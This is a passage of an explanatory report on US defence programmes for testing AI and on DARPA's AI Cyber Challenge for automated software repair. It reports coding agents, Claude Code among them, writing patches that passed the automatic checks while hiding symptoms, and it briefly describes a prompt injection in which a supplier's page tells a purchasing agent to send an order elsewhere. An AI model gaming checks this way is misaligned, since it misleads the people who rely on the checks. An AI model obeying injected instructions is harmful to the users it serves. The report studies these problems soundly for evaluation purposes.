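XAITK also came out of a DARPA programme, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, and NRTK grew out of work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. JATIC has thus brought together software from several older research projects, but different people wrote it using different conventions, and the tools didn't automatically work together.

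### A common interface

One tool might store an image as a NumPy array and another as a PyTorch tensor, which are two formats for the same grid of numbers. Anyone who combined the tools had to write code to convert between the formats. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, developed a common interface to reduce this work. The laboratory first called it jatic-toolbox and renamed it MAITE, for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, in December 2023. The laboratory calls MAITE a standard, although it is software and didn't come from a standards body.

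MAITE divides a test into five types of component:

| Component | What it must do | Example for the supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Return any single item, with its correct answer and a record about it | Photograph 4,172, "person", taken at dusk |
| Data loader | Supply the items in batches | 32 photographs at a time |
| Augmentation | Take a batch and return a changed version | The same photographs with fog added |
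| Model | Take a batch of inputs and return predictions | The truck's classifier |
| Metric | Compare the predictions with the correct answers | The share of people missed |

To find out how fog affects the classifier, a tester runs the photographs through it with and without the fog augmentation and compares the scores. *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the approach with a similar comparison, using two models and a set of images. To test blur instead, the tester changes only the augmentation.

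Before a test starts, the tester needs to know that a new component will fit. Python, the language these tools use, normally lets a programmer pass any kind of data to any function, and the programmer may not discover a mismatch until the program crashes. But programmers can add type hints, labels that state what kind of data a function accepts and returns. A static type checker then reads the code without running it and reports any place where the labels conflict.

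MAITE defines each component as a protocol, which in Python means a list of the features an object must have. A model, for instance, must have a record with an identifier and a function that takes a sequence of arrays and returns a sequence of predictions. When a developer labels a classifier as a MAITE model, the checker compares it with that list. The developer doesn't have to build the classifier from MAITE's code, because anything with the right features will pass.

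MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) explains that a component can match a protocol even if it accepts more kinds of data than the protocol requires or returns a more specific kind. For example, a classifier may always return NumPy arrays, because any tool that can handle arrays in general can handle those. But it fails the check if it accepts only NumPy arrays, because another tool might send it a PyTorch tensor.

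### How much work the interface saves

Suppose testers have ten models, eight datasets and five metrics. Each combination of one model, one dataset and one metric is a possible test pipeline. If every component has a wrapper, a short piece of code that makes it comply with MAITE, the numbers are:

Possible pipelines: 10 × 8 × 5 = 400

Wrappers needed: 10 + 8 + 5 = 23

An eleventh model would add 40 pipelines and need only one more wrapper.

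The figure of 400 separate translations overstates the work the old way required. An engineer could instead write one for each pair of components, which takes 10 × 8 + 10 × 5 + 8 × 5 = 170, and could reuse some of those. That is still far more than 23. Engineers may need to write even fewer than 23, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *API Reference* includes ready-made wrappers for metrics from TorchMetrics, a widely used library, and for the YOLO object detector.

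All the components have to be for the same task. A metric that scores the boxes an object detector draws around people can't score a classifier that only outputs whether an image contains a person. MAITE therefore has one set of protocols for image classification and another for object detection.

Making datasets and metrics easy to combine also makes it easier to choose a flattering result. With eight datasets and five metrics, a vendor gets 40 scores for a single model and could advertise only the best three. Buyers can prevent this by naming the dataset and metric before anyone runs the test.

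### What type checking cannot establish

A type checker can confirm that a component returns four numbers, but not what the numbers mean. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* acknowledges in a footnote that the checker can't verify semantic conditions, the rules about meaning. Developers have to read these rules in the documentation and follow them.

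MAITE describes the box around an object by two opposite corners. Suppose the box around a person runs from (100, 100) to (200, 300), but a detector reports one corner followed by the width and height, as some do, and so returns 100, 100, 100, 200. The checker accepts this output because it is still four numbers. The metric then treats the last two numbers as the opposite corner, which gives a box with no width, and counts a perfect detection as a miss.

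Developers of the Explainable AI Toolkit had to handle two kinds of classifier output when they connected it to MAITE through the xaitk-jatic package. According to the package's documentation, a classifier may return either probabilities or logits, which are raw scores. The toolkit needs probabilities, so the developers had to work out which kind a classifier produced and convert any logits. If the truck's classifier gives logits of 2.0 for a person, 1.0 for an animal and 0.1 for an empty road, the usual conversion makes these 66%, 24% and 10%. A tool that mistook the logits for probabilities and reported everything above 0.5 would report both a person and an animal. MAITE's 2025 documentation still allows either kind of output.

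The same developers found that a classifier might return its answers in a different array format from the one it received, and that the format varied between classifiers. They warned that tools would probably work together less well if each tool needed its own conversion code. MAITE now offers a general array type that lets a function accept any of the common formats and convert it to the one it needs. This should solve much of the problem for tools that adopt it, but the developers expected adoption to be a large job for an established toolkit like theirs.

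Type checking also doesn't show whether a test is worth running. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of roads, 100 of which show a person. A classifier that always answers "empty road" is 99% accurate but misses every person. Its wrapper, the dataset's wrapper and the accuracy metric would all pass the type check. The tester should have measured the share of people missed, because the truck must avoid hitting people, but a type checker has no information about that requirement.

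CDAO's own testers expect such mistakes. In their slides, they advise that "Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system". They also warn that testers will almost certainly make mistakes the first time they separate test data from training data, and should save some data for later. If test photographs have slipped into the training set, the types will still match, but the classifier may do well because it was trained on those same photographs.

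Reproducibility is one of MAITE's stated aims, but its designers admit that no standard exists for building a whole pipeline or for recording what went into it. Two testers could use the same compliant components and get different results if, for example, one of them shrank the photographs first. An outside assessor would need a record of such steps to check a claim about the truck.

### Who uses the tools

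JATIC's effect on military testing is hard to judge from public material. In its slides, CDAO invites programmes to join and says it has supported tests for various programmes, but it doesn't name any that use JATIC. When Kitware (2024) announced a second contract, worth $2.2 million, it said the work would help bring about wider use across the department. Military users might have good reasons not to advertise which tests their systems have passed, so the lack of public names is weak evidence that few programmes use JATIC. Without names, though, outsiders can't check whether the tools have changed any decision to buy or reject a system.

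Outside contributions are also hard to distinguish from paid ones. Most of the organisations that have visibly adapted their software to MAITE, such as Kitware, did so under JATIC contracts. ART has the strongest case for being independent of the Pentagon, since it belongs to an open-source foundation and existed before JATIC. But IBM says its team still leads ART's development, so the library may depend more on one company than its ownership suggests.

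There are some signs of a commercial market. Domino Data Lab's *Mission success* advertises the company's platform as a way to automate CDAO's April 2024 guidance on testing AI models. That guidance isn't binding, so at least one company thinks defence customers will pay to follow it voluntarily. However, a platform can follow the guidance without complying with MAITE. It would be a stronger sign if a vendor with no JATIC contract made its models compatible with MAITE because customers asked.

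The record on maintenance is better. In 2025 Kitware retired a separate package that connected NRTK to MAITE and moved its functions into the main toolkit, according to the nrtk-jatic release notes. This suggests the connection had become a normal part of the product. Kitware has also kept XAITK's package up to date with newer versions of MAITE, and the Armory team kept working after DARPA's programme ended.

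In each of these cases, though, another public contract was available. The Pentagon plans to fund JATIC until fiscal year 2029, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, so nobody yet knows who would maintain MAITE without that money. The interface is probably small enough for its users to maintain. But someone would still have to update dozens of wrappers whenever PyTorch or another library changed, and volunteers tend to drop such dull work.

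### JATIC in 2026 and the move to language models

JATIC has survived several changes in the office that runs it. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed CDAO under its research and engineering chief, and MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left since the start of the year. In March 2026, CDAO's website still listed JATIC among its testing resources. Later in 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue but doesn't name JATIC.

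Checkmaite, which brings the JATIC tools together, is the clearest sign of recent progress. Testers can load their own models and data and run an evaluation through a visual interface or from their own code, without learning each tool separately. They can also save results and search them later, which helps with the missing records.

As of May 2026, Checkmaite's documentation covered only image classification and object detection. CDAO had described these two tasks as JATIC's initial focus, which made sense in 2022, when the Pentagon's best-known uses of AI involved finding objects in pictures. The department has since given its staff access to language models through a service called GenAI.mil and is increasingly interested in AI agents.

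MAITE's design doesn't extend easily to language models or agents. New protocols could describe a language model that takes a question and returns an answer. Defining a metric would be harder, because a MAITE metric compares each prediction with a correct answer, and a request to summarise an intelligence report has many acceptable answers. Agents pose a more basic problem, because MAITE's model protocol covers only a single exchange of inputs for predictions. An agent ordering spare parts for the truck might search a catalogue, read a supplier's page and fill in a form, with each step depending on what it found in the one before. MAITE has no component for the catalogue, the supplier or the form.

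Attacks on agents also differ from attacks on image classifiers. A tester can add noise to a photograph before the classifier sees it, which suits MAITE's augmentation component. An attacker can put an instruction on the supplier's page that tells the agent to send the order to another address. The agent reads that instruction partway through its work, and only if its earlier choices lead it to the page. The tester therefore has to simulate the agent's environment and watch what it does there.

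Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes MAGNET, a separate toolkit for evaluating generative AI that the company is developing alongside its image tools. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, sought a much broader system. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a "harness" that would connect to models from any developer, test agents safely, launch automated attacks and simulate poor network connections. The harness should also measure whether people working with an AI system do better than either would alone.

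The project is called Mystic Depot, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the government wants help creating benchmarks as well as software to run them. Vendors have to show how they would identify the abilities a mission needs, break these down into measurable tasks and keep developers from gaming the scores. These are largely the questions that MAITE leaves to the tester. The government also wants a pluggable architecture that favours no vendor, so the harness's builders will again have to agree on a common interface, but for systems whose correct behaviour is much harder to specify.

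## The AI Cyber Challenge and automated software repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used AI to test and repair ordinary software, whereas JATIC's tools are ordinary software for testing AI. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that could find security flaws in open-source programs and fix them without human help. Contestants didn't have to show that their AI models were dependable, because other software would check what the models produced.

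DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Its targets were simplified programs on an artificial computer system, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning AIxCC team's technical report. AIxCC used real projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Hospitals also depend on open-source code, and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, committed $20 million to the contest, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

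### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

Suppose the supply truck's navigation software uses an open-source library to read map files. The library has room for place names of up to 16 characters but doesn't check their length, so an attacker can use a map with a longer name to cause the kind of memory error that Ivory prevented in HACMS.

A finalist's system would start by analysing the library's code. All seven finalists used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzers work poorly on strict formats. If the library expects a compressed file, almost any random change makes the file invalid, and the library rejects it before reading any names. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that builds a valid compressed map with an overlong name.

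The system then confirms the flaw by running the library on that map with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. If the error appears, the map is a "proof of vulnerability", the contest's term for an input that triggers the flaw. It is not a proof in the sense used in HACMS, but anyone can run the library on it again and see the failure, which rules out most false alarms.

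Next, a language model receives the crash report, searches the code for the cause and writes a patch, such as a check on the length of the name. The system rebuilds the library, tries the malicious map again and runs the project's own tests to check whether everything else still works. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran eight different patching agents and stopped when one of them produced a patch that passed.

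Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared the finalists' systems with standard fuzzers, which found 34 of the final's 63 planted flaws. Six of the finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Language models helped most when a system had to examine a recent change to the code or get past obstacles such as compression. Every system missed two flaws in curl that lay behind several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. Many of the researchers belonged to finalist teams or to Kudu Dynamics, the contest's organiser, so they aren't neutral, but they had access to every system's code and the full results.

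### How the scoring treated mistakes

A correct patch earned between 3 and 6 points, and a proof of vulnerability earned 1 or 2. The value of both fell by half between the start of a challenge and its deadline. A system could earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. It could earn up to seven for correctly grouping the evidence about a flaw, or lose up to seven for grouping it wrongly. The organisers also tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all the teams, so a patch that stopped one malicious map could still fail on another team's.

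Each team's total for a challenge also depended on r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The penalties in Zhang and colleagues' study fit this formula:

share of points kept = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points, while one that was right 50% of the time lost 6% and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

This penalty is mild. Suppose a team has one correct proof of vulnerability, worth 2 points, and a doubtful patch that would earn 6. If it submits the patch and the patch is wrong, r falls to 50% and the team loses about 0.12 points. Submitting therefore raises the team's expected score if the patch has more than about a 2% chance of being right. The penalty grows with repeated guessing, and a team with nine wrong submissions and one right one loses about two-thirds of its points. Still, a volunteer who had to read the doubtful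 patches would want a much stricter rule.

The penalty did decide second place. Only 20 of the 63 patches counted for Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, were correct. Theori lost about 16 points to the penalty and finished 9 behind Trail of Bits, a New York security company, so it won $1.5 million less in prize money. But All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain still came fourth with 14 correct patches out of 60. The rules rewarded correct repairs without heavily penalising bad ones.

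### Results of the August 2025 final

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) first put the number of planted flaws at 70 and later corrected it to 63, so some early accounts understate the success rates. The table uses the corrected total.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
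| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

These totals combine all the teams, and no single system did as well. Team Atlanta had 31 correct patches, some of which may have fixed flaws that nobody had planted. Conditions also changed between the two rounds. In the semifinal, a system ran in a restricted environment and had to produce its own proof of vulnerability before it could score for a patch. For the final, DARPA dropped the proof requirement and gave each team $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, which had improved over the year. The systems almost certainly got better, but the table can't show by how much.

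The final ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing, which probably crippled the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori. Lacrosse, which came last, ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard techniques, applied reliably, could have earned a place in the top three.

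The systems also found real, previously unknown flaws. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, had findings checked before anyone told the projects' maintainers. OpenSSF says the security firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues.

Zhang and colleagues count that the systems repaired 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones, which suggests the planted flaws were easier to repair. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training, and a few were back doors labelled "flag" that a system only had to delete. Every scored challenge also came with a harness, the code that feeds test inputs into a program, which many real projects lack. Nobody knows how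 many real flaws the systems missed, so no discovery rate for real flaws can be compared with the 86% for planted ones.

DARPA gave an average cost of $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The programme manager's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney), count each successful proof, patch, judgement or grouping as a task, so one repaired flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 in total. Dividing each team's spending by its number of correct patches gives about $1,600 per patch for Theori, the lowest figure, and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws but not the engineers' time, which for the winners was spread over two years.

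### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Suppose the patch for the truck's map library rejects any place name longer than ten characters. The malicious map no longer causes a memory error, and if the project's test maps contain only short names, every test also passes. But the truck can no longer load a map that includes Southampton.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often patches pass automatic checks but are still wrong. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a working proof of vulnerability for each of the 63 planted flaws. Its patches passed all the automatic checks for 53 of the flaws, but experts judged only 33 to be correct. Running the language model cost $120, and the expert review took one person-week.

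Several of the wrong patches from Claude Code and a second simple agent hid a symptom. The agents often dealt with an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, which left the cause in place. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

The strongest competition systems made fewer such mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, a university team, had no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11. It ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which probably helped. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta members later reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and judged 20–40% of them wrong, although the wrong ones had all passed the automatic checks. Collecting patches from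 several systems and selecting the most promising one reduced the errors.

A mathematical proof could rule out some of these mistakes, but it would need a specification, which few open-source projects have. Their tests cover whatever past contributors thought to check.

### Release, credits and integration prizes

DARPA planned from the start for the technology to move into practical use. To compete in the final or accept prize money, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final and provided technical support. At the awards, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists that integrated their technology into critical software, including hospital systems. The agencies' announcements didn't name a hospital or utility that had agreed to use it.

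All seven teams released their code, as the rules required. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven systems more than six months after the final and found them largely unusable outside the original teams. The teams had built them for the contest's Microsoft cloud service, which had since shut down, and Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had published a standalone version or instructions for running their systems locally, but users still had to set up their own spending limits and keep the parts from interfering with each other.

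*OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026), a set of slides from May by a member of Team Atlanta, describes the released systems as "largely unmaintained". Two were active, three were inactive and two were archived.

Prizes attract teams that would never apply for a defence contract, but a common weakness of prizes as a method of transfer is that contestants build what earns points. AIxCC awarded no points for running on a maintainer's own computer, so the teams spent their time on other things. The $1.4 million for integration was also small, about 5% of the main prize fund.

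DARPA could have held back more of the money until an outside project had used a system for several months. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight limits on resources, which might not have been a great burden. Chin and colleagues moved parts of Team Atlanta's system to a single machine, taking between one and just over four person-days for each part. However, they knew the system well and had first built a new framework to run it.

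### What people used by late 2026

That framework, OSS-CRS, is the contest's main shared product still in development. It runs bug-finding and patching systems on one machine and cuts off their access to language models when they reach a spending limit. OpenSSF accepted it in 2026 as a "sandbox" project, which brings mentoring, meetings and publicity, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported at a security workshop that by August it could run components from all seven finalists.

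The framework's developers reported ten new flaws in eight projects in March and seven in six projects in August, while Diecks gives 25 in 16 projects. The counts may come from different sets of tests. Team Atlanta ran all these tests itself, so the counts are weak evidence that anyone else uses the framework regularly. DARPA has also stayed involved. A mid-2026 update from Alpha-Omega (2026) lists an ongoing programme that uses the finalists' work to find, verify and disclose flaws.

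AI companies' own tools reached a much larger scale. By June 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned 30,000 codebases and logged more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to company figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of an automated pipeline had validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. This is close to Theori's cost per patch in 2025, but Theori's figure counts only patches that judges accepted, and the flaws were different.

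Newer models have made much of the finalists' AI engineering unnecessary. During the contest, for example, Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models and divided the work into small steps that cheaper models could handle. Less than a year later, it was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, on open-source projects. Checking a model's findings is still useful, because a stronger model can still report a flaw that doesn't exist. OpenAI's pipeline has separate stages for discovery, validation and patching, much like the finalists' systems. The contest's influence on these products is hard to judge, because the AI companies had their own reasons to build them and better models might have led to similar designs anyway.

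As software flaws have become easier to find, the work has shifted to maintainers, many of them volunteers. The curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting valid flaws without patches. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, of which 97 had patches. Some of those reports were presumably too recent to have been acted on, but a 6% repair rate suggests that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck.

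Automatic patches help only if people can review them faster than they could write them. The experts who checked Claude Code's results needed about 45 minutes per flaw. At that rate, reviewing OpenAI's 948 kernel patches would take one person about 18 weeks of full-time work, and kernel code is probably harder to judge.

Some organisations now supply reviewers along with the patches. OpenSSF arranges for people to check AI-generated findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which dozens of the company's engineers work directly with maintainers. In the first week they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Paying those engineers requires continued funding, which AIxCC's prizes did not provide for.

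## CLARA, AIQ and AI Forge set common problems for AI research

The AI Cyber Challenge did not settle how far anyone should trust an AI model itself. Three newer DARPA programmes address this harder problem, and each gives researchers something different to share. CLARA's teams contribute to a common library of software that combines learned models with logical rules. AIQ's mathematicians supply theories that predict how well a model will perform, and a separate team tests the predictions. AI Forge's researchers will work from a list of 15 problems that AI companies and government agencies agreed on in 2026.

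### CLARA combines learning with logic

DARPA invited proposals for its CLARA programme in February 2026. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), contrasts two branches of AI. Machine learning can handle photographs and ordinary language, but it makes mistakes that are hard to explain. Automated reasoning derives conclusions from written rules and facts and provides a proof of each one, but it works only on narrow problems and can become very slow.

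Grosof cites his own 2015 pilot as an example of what rules can do. It checked whether transactions complied with Regulation W, a Federal Reserve rule on dealings between banks and their affiliates. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. These are rough figures from one of the system's developers, and the task suited the method unusually well because the regulation was already a set of written rules.

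According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually attach reasoning tools to a language model or similar system. The model sends a question to an outside program and gets an answer back. CLARA's teams must instead build the reasoning into how a model is trained and how it reaches its answers.

Grosof's example of this is DeepProbLog, a research system that trains a neural network and a set of rules together. Suppose the network looks at two handwritten digits, and the only thing anyone has told it is that they add up to 8. It gives the first digit an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8. It gives the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. The rules of addition allow only one of these pairs to make 8:

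P(total is 8) = P(3 and 5) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training then adjusts the network to raise that probability, which pushes it towards reading a 3 and a 5. After many such sums, the network can learn to read digits that nobody has labelled. Adding digits is much simpler than the supply chains and war games that Grosof has in mind.

### What the proof covers

Grosof defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". Verifiability means that software can check each output with an automatic proof. Strong explainability means that people, ideally including subject experts who know nothing about logic, can follow the proof and edit the rules behind it. Grosof's definition is narrower than NIST's, which covers any evidence that justifies confidence in a claim. A system could produce a clear proof for every answer and still be wrong too often to use, so CLARA also measures error rates.

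One of Grosof's examples is a rule that a weapon should not attack a target too close to a school bus. A simple version might read:

A strike on T is allowed if T is labelled "tank" and no object within 200 metres of T is labelled "school bus".

Suppose a neural network labels T as a tank and the only other object, 90 metres away, as a lorry. The reasoning program concludes that the strike is allowed, and its proof is valid because both conditions hold according to the labels. But the "lorry" is a school bus with snow on its roof. The proof only establishes what follows from the labels, so a wrong label can make the conclusion disastrously wrong.

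The proof does have some value. Lawyers can read the rule before anyone uses the system, and investigators can trace the decision to the label that caused it. If the network recognises the bus, the rule always forbids the strike. A network trained only to answer "fire" or "don't fire" offers none of these benefits.

Larger systems depend on more labels. If a conclusion needs 20 labels to be right, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is:

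0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one proof in five would then rest on at least one false premise. This matters because DARPA wants CLARA's methods to work for "systems of systems", in which one model's output becomes the next model's input.

In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a questioner objected that reasoning with a network's probabilities instead of its labels gives guarantees only when the network is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated network, things rated as 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. DARPA replied that it wanted teams to also provide information about the probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds.

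Bounds would allow a more cautious rule, such as forbidding any strike if the upper bound on the chance of a nearby school bus was above 0.1%. If the network put that chance between 0.05% and 2%, the system would hold fire. Showing that the bounds hold for buses covered in snow would still take the same kind of testing as before. The questioner also asked what probability would be acceptable in such a case. DARPA didn't give one, and it is hard to see how a reasoning program could.

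### Proofs that finish in time

CLARA requires polynomial time because a proof is of little use if it takes too long to compute. Computing time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If it grew exponentially, adding a single fact could double it.

Grosof illustrates the difference with 600 statements that may each be true or false. A complete table of probabilities for every combination would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups are independent of each other, the tables need far fewer:

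60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440

This saving depends on the groups being independent. In the earlier supply truck example, ice covering both sensors made a double failure about eleven times as likely as the calculation that assumed independence suggested. A CLARA system that put the two sensors in separate groups would run quickly but make the same error. A questioner pointed out that in real applications the structure is often unknown or changes with the data. DARPA agreed that learning the structure would be one of the programme's challenges, but rejected the idea that this must lead back to impossibly long computing times.

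Polynomial time is also a loose requirement, because both fast and impractically slow methods can meet it. With 600 facts, a method whose work grows with the cube of the number of facts needs about 216 million steps, which is easy for a computer. A method whose work grows with the tenth power needs about 6 × 10²⁷ steps, which is impractical.

Another of Grosof's techniques saves time by letting the program stop working on some questions and mark them "undefined". This suits a supply planner who doesn't need every answer. In the targeting example, though, the designers would have to make sure that an "undefined" answer about a school bus counts as a reason not to fire.

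### CLARA's targets and shared library

The teams developing CLARA's methods have these main targets:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with no more errors than the best existing system | The same |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than the best existing system | The same |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least one learning and one reasoning method | At least two learning methods and one reasoning method |
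| Computing time | Polynomial when the system is in use | Polynomial in use and in training |
| Training data needed | No target | Less than the best existing system |

Several of these targets are relative to an existing system, and each team proposes that system along with its own application and data. A team could make its targets easier to meet by choosing a weak system. Independent evaluators should limit this, because they help to identify the system used for comparison and check the results.

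Another group builds the common library. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists the library's contents as shared data formats, interfaces and tools that explain a combined system from end to end. The methods teams must write open-source software that fits into the library. At two hackathons, each team will try to solve a problem chosen by the evaluators and may use any tool in the library.

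Only the top methods team at each hackathon gets the prize, so teams have little reason to make their tools easy for rivals to use. When a questioner raised this, DARPA said it might give credit for using other teams' work but would keep the scheme simple. The prizes are small in any case, since the budget rules leave $60,000 for both hackathons out of a maximum award of $2 million per team.

The library may also have the same problem that MAITE had with boxes and corners. A network's output has to become a logical symbol before a rule can use it. DARPA told questioners that the methods teams could handle this step, so two teams might differ on whether "bus" includes minibuses. Their software could exchange the symbol without an error message and still reach the wrong conclusion.

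DARPA (2026) aimed to make the awards by 16 June 2026 and start work on 22 June. On that schedule, the first phase would last until September 2027. DARPA's programme page doesn't name the winning teams. Full verifiability remains a target.

### What an AIQ guarantee would state

AIQ, or Artificial Intelligence Quantified, deals with the network itself. DARPA announced the programme, directed by Patrick Shafto, in May 2024. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, developers test AI with quizzes designed for people, although there is no reason to expect the same answers when someone rewords the questions.

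Statisticians can already offer one kind of guarantee. Suppose a tester picks n questions at random from a large bank and measures a model's accuracy on them. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this figure is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 738 questions and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model's accuracy on the whole bank is within five percentage points of the measured figure. This holds for any model, but it covers only accuracy on that bank, and soldiers will ask questions that aren't in it.

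AIQ's mathematicians try to extend such guarantees to questions that nobody has tested. One approach suggested in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, is to limit how quickly a model's output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance between x and y

Suppose the supply truck's classifier gives one photograph a score of 0.80 and reports a person whenever the score is above 0.50. If L is 2, a change to the photograph of less than 0.15 can't lower the score by 0.30, so we know without testing individual changes that the classifier will still report a person.

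This is much harder to apply to language. "Fire on the hill" and "don't fire on the hill" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while two sentences with the same meaning may share almost no words. A guarantee about rewording needs a measure of distance based on meaning, and finding one may be as hard as the original problem.

DARPA divides the work into three levels. The first covers specific problems and others very like them, the second covers whole classes of problems, and the third concerns which model design suits a given class. For example, a theory at the third level should predict whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's smaller Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning.

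### How AIQ tests its theories

No organisation may both propose theories and run the programme's tests. At the first level, the testers hold back some results, and a theory has to predict them from the rest. The target is a prediction within 5% of the test value, so if a model answers 80% of the held-back questions correctly, a prediction from 76% to 84% meets the target.

That is a reasonable target for a model that is often wrong, but it is of little use for high assurance. Suppose the truck's classifier misses only one person in a million, so it is 99.9999% accurate. A theory that predicted 95% accuracy would meet the target, even though it predicted 50,000 times as many misses as actually occur. For rare failures, the testers would have to apply the 5% margin to the failure rate, and measuring that rate would take millions of trials.

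According to DARPA's call, poor scoring has also led to the belief that AI models suddenly gain new abilities as they grow. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and mistakes are independent, the share of sums it gets completely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. That share seems to leap suddenly, but a theory based on single digits could have predicted the rise.

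The call requires tests on Llama and at least one other open model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. The testers will "close" these models by retraining them slightly, presumably so that nobody can fit a theory to the public versions in advance. Military users will often want a guarantee about a company's newest model, whose internal workings they can't inspect. They would need the company's cooperation to use a theory that requires access to those workings.

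Kitware leads the testing with its MAGNET toolkit. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* lists Kitware's three-year contract at up to $3.7 million and records 13 bids. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists a $1.77 million award to SRI International. Both awards date from May 2025, so the first 18-month phase should have ended with an evaluation around November 2026.

The published results so far concern how to record a test. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted the company's paper on "evaluation cards". A card sets out what a developer claims about a system and under which constraints, and serves as a kind of contract with the evaluator. For the truck, it could name the classifier's version, limit the claim to daylight on paved roads and state the permitted miss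 rate. Such a card would solve some of the record-keeping problems that MAITE left open, but it is not a mathematical guarantee. DARPA's page for AIQ lists no results.

### How AI Forge chose its challenges

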